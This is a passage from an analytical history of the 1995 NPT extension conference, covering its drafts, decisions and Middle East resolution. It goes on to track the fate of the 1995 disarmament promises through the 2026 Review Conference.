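### Three drafts on 5 May

The Canadian text provided only that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". When Westdal presented it on the afternoon of 5 May, the Philippines joined from the floor as the 104th sponsor, and by 11 May there were 111.

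Mexico also proposed indefinite extension, but with a list of recommended measures on disarmament and other subjects. Its first draft had included the measures but left the duration blank. Marín Bosch explained that by the end of April a majority plainly supported indefinite extension, and that opposing it would have been "tantamount to political suicide". Mexico therefore accepted indefinite extension and tried to get something in return. It did not seek sponsors for its proposal.

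Eleven governments submitted the third draft, which proposed rolling 25-year periods that only a majority could stop: Indonesia, Iran, Jordan, Malaysia, Mali, Myanmar, Nigeria, North Korea, Papua New Guinea, Thailand and Zimbabwe. Three more joined later. The group was mixed. It included North Korea, which had tried to leave the treaty two years earlier, and Papua New Guinea, a member of the South Pacific Forum, which had endorsed indefinite extension. Venezuela, whose proposal the draft resembled, did not sponsor it, and neither did Egypt.

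The sponsors of Canada's proposal could now have won a vote if they had all attended and voted as promised. But Wisnumurti estimated that about 38 non-aligned governments, roughly a fifth of the members, would have abstained or voted against. Many supporters feared that such a result would weaken the treaty, so Dhanapala looked for a decision that nobody would insist on putting to a vote.

### What explains the majority

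Delegates disagreed about how much pressure had mattered. Wisnumurti said the sponsors had won their majority through "pressure tactics against smaller countries", and that even some small Western states had complained to him. Taylhardat said a great power needed only to remind a poor country of the help it provided. Westdal admitted there had been pressure, as there always is on important questions, but called it "simply wrong" to see the result as a power play by the nuclear-weapon states. None of the three was neutral, since Westdal's government had run the winning campaign and the other two governments had lost.

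The evidence is most specific for Mexico and Venezuela. The United States had just rescued Mexico from a financial crisis. Craig and colleagues report that Secretary of State Warren Christopher drew attention to the rescue shortly before the conference, and that John Holum, the head of the arms control agency, said it was "not one we'll forget about". Marín Bosch, who had every reason to complain, said that Graham never linked the aid to the treaty and that as far as he knew there was no link. But Graham had insinuated that making the treaty permanent would be better for nuclear cooperation between the two countries. The head of Venezuela's delegation attributed its change of position to pressure.

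Neither country's vote was needed in the end. If pressure decided the outcome, it was pressure on small governments whose dealings with Washington or Paris are harder to trace. Their support mattered most before the conference, when 92 states backed indefinite extension. Without the dozen French-speaking African states, the count would have been about 80, and the non-aligned ministers would have gone to Bandung knowing that indefinite extension lacked a majority.

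Rauf and Johnson accept that the powerful states used heavy pressure but think those states misjudged what it achieved. The two argue that most governments had already decided, for their own security, that they wanted indefinite extension or something close to it, and that many found the constant démarches irritating. There is good evidence for this. South Asian members such as Bangladesh and the Maldives, which are near India and Pakistan, supported indefinite extension. The heads of the nuclear industries in three or four developing countries believed that a long extension would help them obtain reactors and loans.

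But a government could want security without wanting the treaty to be permanent. Rauf and Johnson say some governments regarded a 25-year rolling extension as tantamount to an indefinite one, with some additional leverage over the nuclear-weapon states, so a government that wanted both security and leverage had good reason to prefer it. Shared security interests can explain why nobody tried to end the treaty in 1995, but not why so few governments sponsored the rolling draft.

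In a later book, *Networked Nonproliferation* (2022), Onderco argues that the United States won because it could work through a wide network of partners. The record of the campaign supports this. A Russian suggested the list of sponsors, a British official supplied the text, and Canada collected the signatures. France had influence in Africa that Washington lacked, and South Africa, which was not acting for the United States, kept the non-aligned ministers from uniting against indefinite extension.

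Craig and colleagues agree that the network mattered, but regard it as a product of American dominance after the Cold War. They argue that the United States succeeded in 1995, when both superpowers together had failed to obtain a permanent treaty in 1968, because the collapse of the Soviet Union gave Washington a stronger motive and more freedom to act. Nuclear weapons were now, in their view, the main way for a weaker state to resist the United States, which sent 58 people to the 1995 conference, compared with 25 in 1985. Non-aligned governments could no longer threaten to move closer to Moscow, and one American official boasted to *The Washington Post* that "we've helped to kill the NAM", meaning the Non-Aligned Movement.

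The argument about Moscow is weaker than it looks, because the superpowers were also on the same side in 1968, and non-aligned states could not play them off against each other on this question then either. The governments that had forced a time limit on the treaty were mostly American allies, Italy above all. In 1995 Italy told the conference that the world had changed profoundly and that the danger now came from the spread of weapons to new states and terrorists. Switzerland, which had refused in 1967 to commit itself indefinitely, also accepted permanence. The end of the Cold War explains these changes well, since neither country still had much reason to keep a nuclear option open. Such changes gave the campaign most of the 60 or so supporters it had in January 1995.

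Craig and colleagues also write that the United States "outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states". The counts do not support this if it refers to the treaty's duration, since a majority favoured indefinite extension before the conference opened. It is more accurate about disarmament, on which many supporters of indefinite extension wanted more than the nuclear-weapon states would give. American dominance also cannot explain the timing, because the United States was as dominant in September 1994, when its side was losing the argument over procedure, as it was in May 1995. Between those dates the campaign won over about 40 more governments, while the opposition failed to agree on an alternative.

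Taylhardat believed that the members would have chosen his 25-year proposal in a free vote. That is possible, but he had presented it well before the conference, and even the governments that liked the idea did not unite behind it. Rauf and Johnson claim only that the rolling extension might have attracted wider support if the non-aligned leaders had agreed on it months earlier. By the time those leaders settled on 25 years, at the end of April, 60 governments had signed the Canadian text.

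## What the 1995 conference adopted and how far it binds

Dhanapala wanted to avoid a vote on the treaty's duration, and the result of a vote was less certain than the 103 sponsors of Canada's draft suggested. Delegates would have voted on all the rival drafts at the same time, and Dhanapala and Rydell point out that Mexico's draft, which combined permanence with a list of disarmament measures, appealed to many governments that had signed Canada's. Dhanapala therefore set out to write a text that the losing side could let pass without a vote.

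### Drafting in a small group

From the second week, Dhanapala negotiated in a group of 25 delegations, modelled on one that Mohamed Shaker had used as president of the 1985 Review Conference. He invited the five nuclear-weapon states, the conference's officers, the coordinators of the political groups, and governments with strong views, such as Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Most of the 175 delegations were therefore absent while the group negotiated the texts, and the coordinators were supposed to report back to them.

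South Africa supplied the first draft, a set of principles that members could use as a "yardstick" for progress. Dhanapala asked its delegation to split the work into one document on principles and another on strengthening the treaty's reviews. Peter Goosen, the South African negotiator, told Welsh that his side might have won stronger wording by a vote, but believed that only a consensus would bind everyone to the document.

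The non-aligned governments changed these drafts. Ali Alatas, Indonesia's foreign minister, met Dhanapala on 5 May and asked for explicit links between the documents. Indonesia also wanted the text on reviews to include specific disarmament objectives. The negotiators moved the objectives to the other document, whose title became "Principles and Objectives". According to Nugroho Wisnumurti, Indonesia's ambassador to the UN, the principles became a formal decision of the conference only because non-aligned governments pressed for it. Adolfo Taylhardat of Venezuela got "enhancing" changed to "strengthening" in the text on reviews, but the nuclear powers rejected "monitor".

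Dhanapala wrote the extension decision himself. His draft of 7 May began "Decides, by consensus," and stated that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some governments were willing to acknowledge that majority but did not want to appear to agree with it, so by 9 May he had removed "by consensus". In the final version, the conference decided that the treaty would remain in force indefinitely, "as a majority exists" among its members for doing so. A government that opposed permanence could accept this as a fact about what other governments wanted. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the result as "a consensus that a majority existed".

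Taylhardat saw little sense in the formula, telling Welsh that a conference can turn a majority into a consensus but not a consensus into a majority. His objection would be serious if the majority had only been claimed, but 111 governments had signed Canada's proposal by 11 May, 21 more than the treaty required.

### The meeting of 11 May

The decisive meeting, on 11 May, began more than two hours late after last-minute consultations. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Dhanapala put three drafts to the delegates together, on reviews, principles and extension. He told them that a majority "exists" under Article X and that a vote would not be necessary, then asked whether anyone objected. Nobody did, and the texts became Decisions 1, 2 and 3. The sponsors of the Canadian, Mexican and Indonesian proposals had already agreed not to pursue them.

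Dhanapala then asked the conference to waive its 24-hour notice rule and adopt a resolution on the Middle East, which delegations had received that morning in English only. The resolution also passed without a vote.

Twenty-four governments explained their positions after the decision, and several objected to it. Malaysia said that indefinite extension "does not have the consensus of the Conference" and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Nigeria and Egypt said they could not support indefinite extension. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 18th Meeting* (1995), Iraq called the decision "the tyranny of the majority" and argued that the procedure did not conform to Article X.

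Iraq's legal argument is weak. Article X requires a decision by a majority of the members, not a ballot, and a majority had put their names on a public list. Iraq could also have objected when Dhanapala asked for objections. Decision 3 binds every member, including those that spoke against it and the three that stayed away, because the drafters in 1968 gave a majority the power to decide for all.

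### Stronger reviews and a disarmament programme

Decision 1 kept the five-yearly Review Conference and gave its preparatory committee more to do. From 1997 the committee would meet in each of the three years before a conference, normally for ten working days each time, with a fourth session if necessary. Earlier committees had dealt mainly with procedure, but the new ones would also discuss how to carry out the treaty, including the principles and objectives in Decision 2, and make recommendations. Review Conferences would "look forward as well as back" and could set up smaller bodies to work on particular subjects.

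Decision 2 contains twenty principles and objectives. The table sets out the main ones, in the wording published in United Nations' *Final Document* (1995).

| Subject | What the members agreed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Complete the negotiations on a comprehensive test ban; until it takes effect, the nuclear-weapon states "should exercise utmost restraint" | No later than 1996 |
| Bomb material | "Immediate commencement and early conclusion" of talks on a ban on producing it | None |
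| Existing arsenals | "Systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to reduce them, with elimination as an ultimate goal | None |
| Security assurances | "Further steps should be considered", which "could" include a binding agreement | None |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | Additional zones "would be welcome" | By the 2000 Review Conference |
| Nuclear exports | New sales only to non-nuclear-weapon states that accept inspection of their whole nuclear programme and make a binding promise not to acquire the bomb | Applies to new contracts |
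| States outside the treaty | All to join "at the earliest date" | None |

The first three rows make up the conference's "programme of action" for Article VI. Only the test ban among them has a deadline, and by 1995 the nuclear powers gave up little by accepting it. According to Miguel Marín Bosch, Mexico's chief negotiator, China, Russia, the United States and Britain had been comfortable with 1996 since the previous year, and perhaps only France had given way. He told Welsh that the nuclear-weapon states were otherwise no more committed to disarmament than they had been ten years earlier. He had asked them for a programme of their own, and they had refused.

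His own government was more positive in public. Mexico told the conference on 11 May that members had accepted the idea of a disarmament programme, for which it had campaigned for years. Both statements can be true, because Mexico had won the phrase "programme of action" but not the content it wanted. Malaysia complained that the nuclear-weapon states, confident that they had the votes, had refused specific objectives with deadlines. The Philippines, which had sponsored Canada's text, called Decisions 1 and 2 "sugar-coating mechanisms" that made permanence easier to accept.

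Decision 2 still gave the non-nuclear-weapon states specific steps by which to judge progress on disarmament, which they had lacked for 25 years. Article VI names no particular step, so a government accused of neglecting it could always point to some other activity. After 1995, members could ask whether the test ban was finished, whether talks on bomb material had begun and whether arsenals were shrinking.

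### Naming Israel

Egypt had tied its position on extension to Israel's nuclear programme long before the conference. Dhanapala and Rydell cite an account by Thomas Graham, the American envoy, that Egypt told the United States in 1994 it would not support even a long extension unless Israel first took a "concrete step" towards joining the treaty. Israel took no such step, and sent observers to the conference in New York.

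On 9 May, with the other texts nearly finished, 14 Arab governments submitted a resolution that called on Israel by name to join the treaty without delay. The United States objected to singling out one country and would accept Israel's name only if the text also named Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, the Arab states that had not joined. None of the three had nuclear facilities, and they did not want to be named. Iraq later called the comparison with Israel "utterly bizarre and risible".

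Egypt's ambassador, Nabil Elaraby, appealed to Dhanapala for help, and Dhanapala asked the conference for another day. The new text solved the problem by naming no country. It "notes with concern" that some nuclear facilities in the Middle East are outside international inspection, and calls on all states of the region, "without exception", to join the treaty. Israel was the only state in the region to which both passages applied. The resolution also calls on Middle Eastern governments to take practical steps towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and on all the treaty's members, particularly the nuclear-weapon states, to make their "utmost efforts" to help.

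The Arab governments would not sponsor this version. Dhanapala asked Graham whether the treaty's three depositaries (the United States, Russia and Britain, which keep its official records) would sponsor it instead, and they agreed. Shaker, who was in the Egyptian delegation, conceded that the text was "watered down" but saw the new sponsors as an advantage, because three nuclear powers were now responsible for pursuing the matter. On the morning of 11 May, after Iran objected to a reference to the Arab–Israeli peace process, Dhanapala read out an amendment that also mentioned "other efforts".

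Syria, Lebanon and Libya rejected the resolution anyway, and Jordan regretted that it did not call on Israel directly. Dhanapala, however, believes that the conference had to settle this dispute to adopt indefinite extension without a vote. If he is right, that outcome depended partly on the resolution, though Decision 3 does not mention it.

### Was the extension conditional?

Governments disagreed from the first afternoon about how the promises affected the treaty's permanence. Iran told the conference that Decisions 1 and 2 were "part and parcel" of the extension and had made possible a "conditional indefinite extension". Wisnumurti told Welsh that the members had "an indefinite extension but with some conditions". Belize, which had supported permanence, described the nuclear-weapon states as trustees of global security and the other members as the people who had set up the trust and could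 revoke it if the trustees broke their commitments. It said the extension was, in some senses, only "rhetorically" unconditional.

The wording of Decision 3 does not support this reading. The operative sentence gives majority support as the only reason the treaty continues, and has no "provided that" or "as long as". The other two decisions appear only in the preamble, where the conference is "emphasizing" them. The package also lacks the rules a condition would need, such as who judges whether the nuclear-weapon states have failed and whether the treaty then ends or reverts to a fixed term. Christopher Westdal, the Canadian ambassador, praised Dhanapala for writing "nonconditioning text", so the omission was deliberate.

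A conditional extension also faced a legal obstacle, because on Graham's reading of Article X a substantive condition would have amended the treaty. If the members had made the extension depend on a test ban by 1996, a government that wanted to leave could have claimed that the extension was invalid.

Some of the harshest critics of the outcome read it as unconditional. Malaysia said indefinite extension gave the nuclear-weapon states "a carte blanche", and Nigeria said it removed the urge to negotiate quickly on disarmament. Of the supporters who spoke on 11 May, only Belize called the outcome unconditional. France, speaking for the European Union, said the other two decisions would help members carry out the treaty better. The United States and Russia did not speak.

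The text and the negotiations best support the reading that the promises and the extension were linked, but that the extension did not depend on the promises being kept. Several governments gave the promises as their reason for accepting permanence. South Africa said Decisions 1 and 2 were why it "feels able to support" the extension. Kenya, which had hoped for rolling 25-year periods, said it would have sponsored the Canadian proposal if it had come as part of such a package. Bangladesh called the three decisions "an integral whole", and Indonesia said they were "of equal importance".

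Dhanapala described Decision 3 as legally binding and the other two decisions as "politically binding". He writes that he did not mean governments could ignore those two when their policies changed. Goosen also described the promises as political commitments, and Westdal's praise for the wording suggests the same view. The people who drafted the package therefore give little support to the claim that it made the treaty's permanence legally conditional.

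Decision 2 may still have some legal weight. It describes the test ban, the talks on bomb material and the reductions as "important in the full realization and effective implementation of article VI". Lawyers may interpret a treaty in light of later agreements among its members, so a government could argue that the members had agreed on what honest compliance with Article VI involves. The argument is reasonable, but "important" is weaker than "required". A state that missed the 1996 date for the test ban would not automatically have broken the treaty, though it would have had more trouble showing good faith.

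### Permanence with accountability

Westdal told the conference that its members had achieved "permanence with accountability", which Canada had long sought. He meant this as an answer to non-nuclear governments that feared losing their bargaining power once the treaty had no end date. Permanence would also bind the nuclear-weapon states to Article VI, and they would now have to account for themselves more often. "We will visit the dentist four years out of every five," he said, counting three years of preparatory meetings and the year of the Review Conference.

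Bangladesh accepted this argument and called the extension a permanent pledge of accountability. Behrouz Moradi of the Iranian mission had wanted rolling periods, but he saw one advantage in permanence, since the nuclear powers could no longer blame their inaction on the treaty's uncertain future.

The package sets no penalty for a state that misses a promise. If the test ban was not ready in 1996, the other members could complain at the 1997 preparatory meeting and at the next Review Conference, but the nuclear-weapon states could still block any criticism at the Review Conference because, by custom, decisions there were made by consensus. Dhanapala and Rydell note that the treaty has no permanent secretariat or executive council to respond between meetings. A dissatisfied government could withdraw, but it would then lose its neighbours' promises as well as those of the nuclear powers.

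South Africa had accepted this weakness to avoid endangering a treaty that protected it. That is a strong argument against making the loss of the treaty the penalty, but milder arrangements were possible. Mexico had proposed that members negotiate between Review Conferences and set goals "with specific time-frames" wherever possible. These proposals would have increased the pressure on the nuclear-weapon states without putting the treaty at risk, but the final text contains neither.

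Two of the diplomats Welsh interviewed doubted that more meetings would be enough. Taylhardat regretted that there would be no more extension conferences, and cited the effort governments had put into this one as evidence that such conferences matter. Marín Bosch predicted that unless 30 to 50 countries kept up the work, the preparatory meetings would "peter out" and governments would start asking to skip a year.

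Graham, who had campaigned for indefinite extension, wrote after the conference that failure to keep the promises made there, especially on reducing arsenals, would endanger the treaty's permanent status. This was a political judgement, since no legal mechanism would have produced that result. If he was right, the penalty for breaking the promises was the risk that disappointed members would gradually stop supporting the treaty, which would also harm the non-nuclear-weapon states.

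### Why there was no final declaration

The conference failed in its second task, which was to review how members had carried out the treaty. Of the three committees that did the work, those on inspections and on peaceful nuclear energy agreed on most of their reports. Main Committee I, which covered disarmament and the transfer of nuclear weapons, missed its deadline and produced 32 pages full of square brackets marking wording that delegations had not accepted.

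Part of the trouble came from an unexpected challenge from Mexico. The Acronym Institute reports that Mexico's Marín Bosch used information from Greenpeace to argue that American help to the British weapons programme violated Article I, although the drafters had worded the article to permit such help. He also asked whether the United States would be handing over control of its bombs in Europe if allied pilots flew them. The NATO governments concerned denied any breach. The committee produced eight versions of one paragraph on nuclear cooperation between allies. It also deadlocked over Israel, because non-aligned states wanted to express "great and serious concerns" about Israel's nuclear capability and the United States would not allow an explicit condemnation.

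The third dispute was over Article VI. The committee's chairman, Isaac Ayewah of Nigeria, argued the non-aligned case himself and, according to Dhanapala and Rydell, did not try to be a neutral broker. By the early evening of 12 May, the drafting committee had settled the language on security assurances and peaceful uses, but still had 19 disputed paragraphs on Article VI and 11 on the transfer and acquisition of weapons.

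Many participants blamed a lack of time for the failure to agree on a declaration. Senior diplomats had spent the conference in Dhanapala's consultations, leaving junior colleagues in the committees, and everyone was exhausted. Westdal also mentioned "bruised feelings". But more time might not have helped, because governments had also failed to agree about Article VI in 1980 and 1990. Dhanapala's explanation is more convincing. The non-aligned states had already compromised on the extension and were unwilling to do so again, while the nuclear-weapon states had obtained indefinite extension and had little reason to make concessions for a declaration. Both sides preferred no text to one that might weaken their position in later negotiations. The non-nuclear-weapon states had also lost their main leverage the day before, when the members settled the treaty's duration.

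Dhanapala led a last round of talks on the night of 12 May. He and the delegates considered recording the disagreements, as Shaker had done in 1985, but could not agree on that either. He opened the closing session at 10.30 p.m., and the conference adopted a final document without a declaration. The document included the three committees' reports as they had stood on 5 and 8 May, without the compromises negotiators had reached since.

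## What became of the 1995 promises

The nuclear-weapon states met the one deadline they accepted in May 1995, for completing a comprehensive test ban. Negotiators finished the treaty in 1996, and all five states signed it on 24 September. But it has never entered into force, and the record on the promises without deadlines is mostly worse. The main exception is arsenal reduction, which was substantial before it stopped.

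### The test ban

Until the test ban took effect, the nuclear-weapon states were supposed to show "utmost restraint". China tested a weapon on 15 May 1995, four days after the members made the treaty permanent, and three more by the end of July 1996. France ended its pause in testing and carried out six tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. Both governments wanted to finish their programmes before a ban stopped them.

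India, which took part in the test-ban talks, blocked the finished text in Geneva. It objected that the text set no timetable for disarmament and required India's ratification before the treaty could take effect. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states that had nuclear reactors ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) points out that the missing ratifications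 prevent on-site inspections that could settle an accusation of secret testing. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, though, and a government that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending.

The ban has restrained testing far more than its legal status suggests. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has acknowledged conducting a nuclear explosion since July 1996. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since then.

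That restraint is now less secure. In October 2025 President Trump threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", and in February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret test on 22 June 2020 with a yield of about ten tons of TNT. According to the Arms Control Association's *An Action Agenda for Renewing Action On the NPT's Disarmament Pillar*, the seismic signals from that day neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear explosion. China told the 2026 Review Conference that it was keeping to its moratorium. The United States tried and failed to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the conference's draft document. Yet on 21 May it joined France and Britain in endorsing better detection of tests "of any yield", so that nuclear-weapon states would adhere to a zero-yield standard.

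### Bomb material

Decision 2 called for the "immediate commencement" of talks on a ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had agreed on a mandate for the talks in March 1995. The Conference works by consensus and did not set up a committee until August 1998. The committee met for a few weeks, produced no text and was not renewed.

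China then linked the subject to talks on weapons in space, which the United States refused to hold. In 2004 the United States said that no one could effectively verify such a ban. In 2009 the conference adopted a work programme that included the negotiations, but Pakistan prevented it from starting. Pakistan argued that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock of material.

The nuclear-weapon states are therefore not solely to blame, since Pakistan is not a party to the treaty and promised nothing in 1995. But their own disputes took up the years before Pakistan's veto, and they could have negotiated a ban among themselves. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, but China has not.

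### Arsenals since 1995

The table compares how many warheads each government's armed forces held in 1995 and at the beginning of 2026, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The 1995 figures come from *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, and the 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) for the Federation of American Scientists.

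| State | 1995 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,904 | 3,700 | Down 66% |
| Russia | 18,179 | 4,400 | Down 76% |
| Britain | 234 | 225 | Down 4% |
| France | 500 | 290 | Down 42% |
| China | 234 | 620 | Up 165% |
| All five | 30,051 | 9,235 | Down 69% |

Adding retired warheads makes the reduction slightly larger, from about 45,000 to 11,677. By either count, the nuclear-weapon states as a group did more on this promise than on any other.

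About two thirds of the fall in usable warheads came in the first ten years. The end of the Cold War explains much of it. Kristensen and colleagues criticise officials who credit the reduction since the 1986 peak to recent arms agreements, because most of it happened in the 1990s.

Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads in the nine nuclear-armed states fell to a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has risen every year since, to 9,745. The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones. Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads will soon be added faster than retired ones are dismantled.

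China accounts for most of the recent growth. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silos. The US Defense Department expects it to have up to 1,000 warheads by 2030. Britain raised its ceiling to 260 warheads in 2021, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal. Both governments have stopped publishing the size of their stockpiles, which makes the reductions harder to check.

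The last limits on the two largest arsenals ended on 5 February 2026. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired without either of them deciding to end it.

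In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for another year if the United States did the same (Arms Control Association, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). Trump turned the offer down hours after the treaty expired. According to DW (2026), he called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said that nuclear experts should work on a modernised one. There was still no replacement by the time of the Review Conference.

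### How the nuclear-weapon states explain themselves

The nuclear-weapon states have made larger cuts than the 1995 comparison shows. The American stockpile is 88 per cent smaller than in 1965, and the Russian one is 89 per cent smaller than in 1985. According to Kristensen and Norris, the United States dismantled more than 13,000 warheads between 1990 and 2013. Britain has fewer than half the warheads it held in the 1970s. France closed its Pacific test site and dismantled its land-based missiles.

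The nuclear-weapon states say that further steps toward disarmament depend on what other states do. Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026) reports that American opponents of New START argued it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China at once. At the 2026 conference, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said that all five states had duties under Article VI and proposed talks among them. China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such talks. Russia blames the United States for refusing its offer to extend the New START limits, and has long wanted British and French weapons included in any count.

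Each of these arguments has some merit. A treaty that binds only two countries becomes harder to defend as a third builds up its arsenal. But SIPRI notes that even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. Its growth is therefore a weak reason for refusing to keep existing limits for one year. China can reasonably ask the two largest powers to cut first, but that does not justify multiplying its own arsenal after promising in 1995 to work for reductions.

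The nuclear-weapon states have a stronger legal case than political one. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* observes that modernising arsenals may still be lawful under Article VI, while many non-nuclear governments regard it as a breach of the treaty's spirit. It is harder to argue that the five states were acting lawfully in 2026, though, because Article VI requires negotiations and they were not holding any on disarmament.

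### Security assurances and nuclear exports

The 1995 conference said only that further steps on security assurances "should be considered", and the nuclear-weapon states have taken few since. Non-nuclear members still have no general treaty on these assurances, only the national statements that the nuclear-weapon states made in April 1995.

Regional zones have made more progress. Southeast Asia agreed on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in December 1995 and Africa in April 1996, well before the target of 2000. Five Central Asian states followed in 2006. Britain, France and the United States signed the South Pacific protocols in March 1996, after the French tests ended. But the United States has not ratified its protocols for the South Pacific, Africa or Central Asia, so its promises to those regions are not legally in force.

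In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept inspection of their whole nuclear programme. India had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and keeps its military plants closed to inspectors, yet the exemption let it buy reactors on terms that treaty members had been told no country outside the treaty would get.

### The Middle East resolution

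The United Arab Emirates, Djibouti and Oman joined the treaty by early 1997, leaving Israel as the only Middle Eastern state outside it. The three sponsors of the 1995 resolution did little to advance the proposed zone over the next 15 years.

At the 2010 Review Conference, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia agreed to convene, with the UN Secretary-General, a regional conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Jaakko Laajava, a Finnish diplomat, consulted the governments of the region, but Israel and the Arab states did not agree on an agenda. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference would not take place.

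Arab governments then turned to the UN General Assembly, where they did not need consensus. In 2018 it voted to hold a conference on the zone every year until the participants concluded a treaty. The first session met in November 2019. The United States and Israel, the region's only nuclear-armed state, have stayed away, so the participants can draft rules for a zone but cannot bring Israel into it.

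### The Review Conferences from 2000 to 2022

The stronger review process was meant to sustain these promises, and at first it did. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states negotiated directly with the New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven governments that included Ireland, Mexico and South Africa. The conference then adopted 13 practical steps on disarmament by consensus. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which went further than anything they had said in 1995. Other steps covered the test ban, a treaty on bomb material within five years, irreversible cuts, and the preservation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In return, the text tied the reductions to international stability and "undiminished security for all", which a nuclear-weapon state could cite when it did not want to make cuts.

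Several of the 13 steps had failed within two years. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and START II never took effect. By the 2005 conference, the Bush administration no longer accepted the steps as a guide and wanted to concentrate on Iran and North Korea. Egypt insisted that earlier commitments still counted, and Iran objected to being singled out. Delegates spent more than half of the four weeks on the agenda and the allocation of work, and the conference ended without agreed conclusions.

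The mood was better at the 2010 conference. President Obama had committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow had signed New START a few weeks earlier. Members adopted a plan of 64 actions, 22 of them on disarmament, and the plan for a Middle East conference. The nuclear-weapon states agreed to report in 2014 on their disarmament efforts. The action plan reaffirmed much of what members had agreed in 2000, a sign of how little of it governments had carried out since.

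The 2015 conference failed over the Middle East. Egypt and other Arab states wanted a fixed date for the postponed regional meeting, and the draft would have required the UN Secretary-General to convene it by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada refused, largely because the meeting could have gone ahead without Israel's agreement. The pandemic delayed the next conference until August 2022, when Russia alone rejected the final draft because it referred to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied.

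In both years a regional dispute blocked the document on the last day, but the disarmament sections were already weak. Because the conferences customarily adopt documents by consensus, a government that dislikes the disarmament text does not have to object if another government is going to block the document anyway. This makes it hard to tell whether disagreement over disarmament would also have prevented adoption.

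### New York, 2026

The eleventh Review Conference opened on 27 April 2026, two months after American and Israeli attacks on Iran and less than three months after New START expired. A preparatory meeting in 2025 had failed to agree on recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*.

Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided over the conference. He circulated a 13-page first draft unusually early to leave more time for bargaining, and revised it four times. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026), a researcher who followed the conference, credits this method with bringing the members much closer to agreement than many had expected. The last version, eight pages long, appeared at midnight as the final day began.

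Much of what negotiators cut from the drafts of the 2026 conference's outcome document concerned the promises of 1995 and later commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last drafts. Negotiators removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, moratoriums on bomb material and legally binding security assurances. They also removed the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Keeping it would have answered the main fear of the governments that had opposed indefinite extension in 1995.

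The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed in public about whose arsenal was the problem, but the Arms Control Association reports that they worked together to cut specific commitments from the text. The last version called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future talks, rather than for negotiations. It still urged ratification of the test ban, because a large majority of members defended that language.

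Proposals for strengthening the review process were also weakened. Earlier drafts would have had the nuclear-weapon states present reports on their disarmament record at interactive sessions in every five-year cycle. The final draft limited this to the next cycle and to a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy took to mean a session closed to outside organisations. Viet also removed paragraphs on North Korea and on the safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia. Japan, South Korea and several European governments were unhappy with the removals.

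One passage was still in brackets. Paragraph 15 expressed concern about unresolved breaches of inspection agreements and ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States had insisted on that statement, and neither it nor Iran would give way.

Consultations on 22 May did not close the gap. In the morning the members set the dates of their next meetings and rejected a proposal from the Netherlands and others to hold the next Review Conference a year early, in 2030. By the end of the session Viet had announced that there was still no consensus. He could then either withhold the draft or put it to the conference, where Iran or the United States, depending on the wording, would have to reject it publicly.

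When the delegates returned at about five in the afternoon, Viet told them he did not intend to put the document forward. He explained afterwards that no state had blocked consensus, because there had been no consensus, and that he wanted to remain neutral. His decision meant that the governments concerned did not have to refuse the text publicly, and that no other government had to show whether it would have accepted it.

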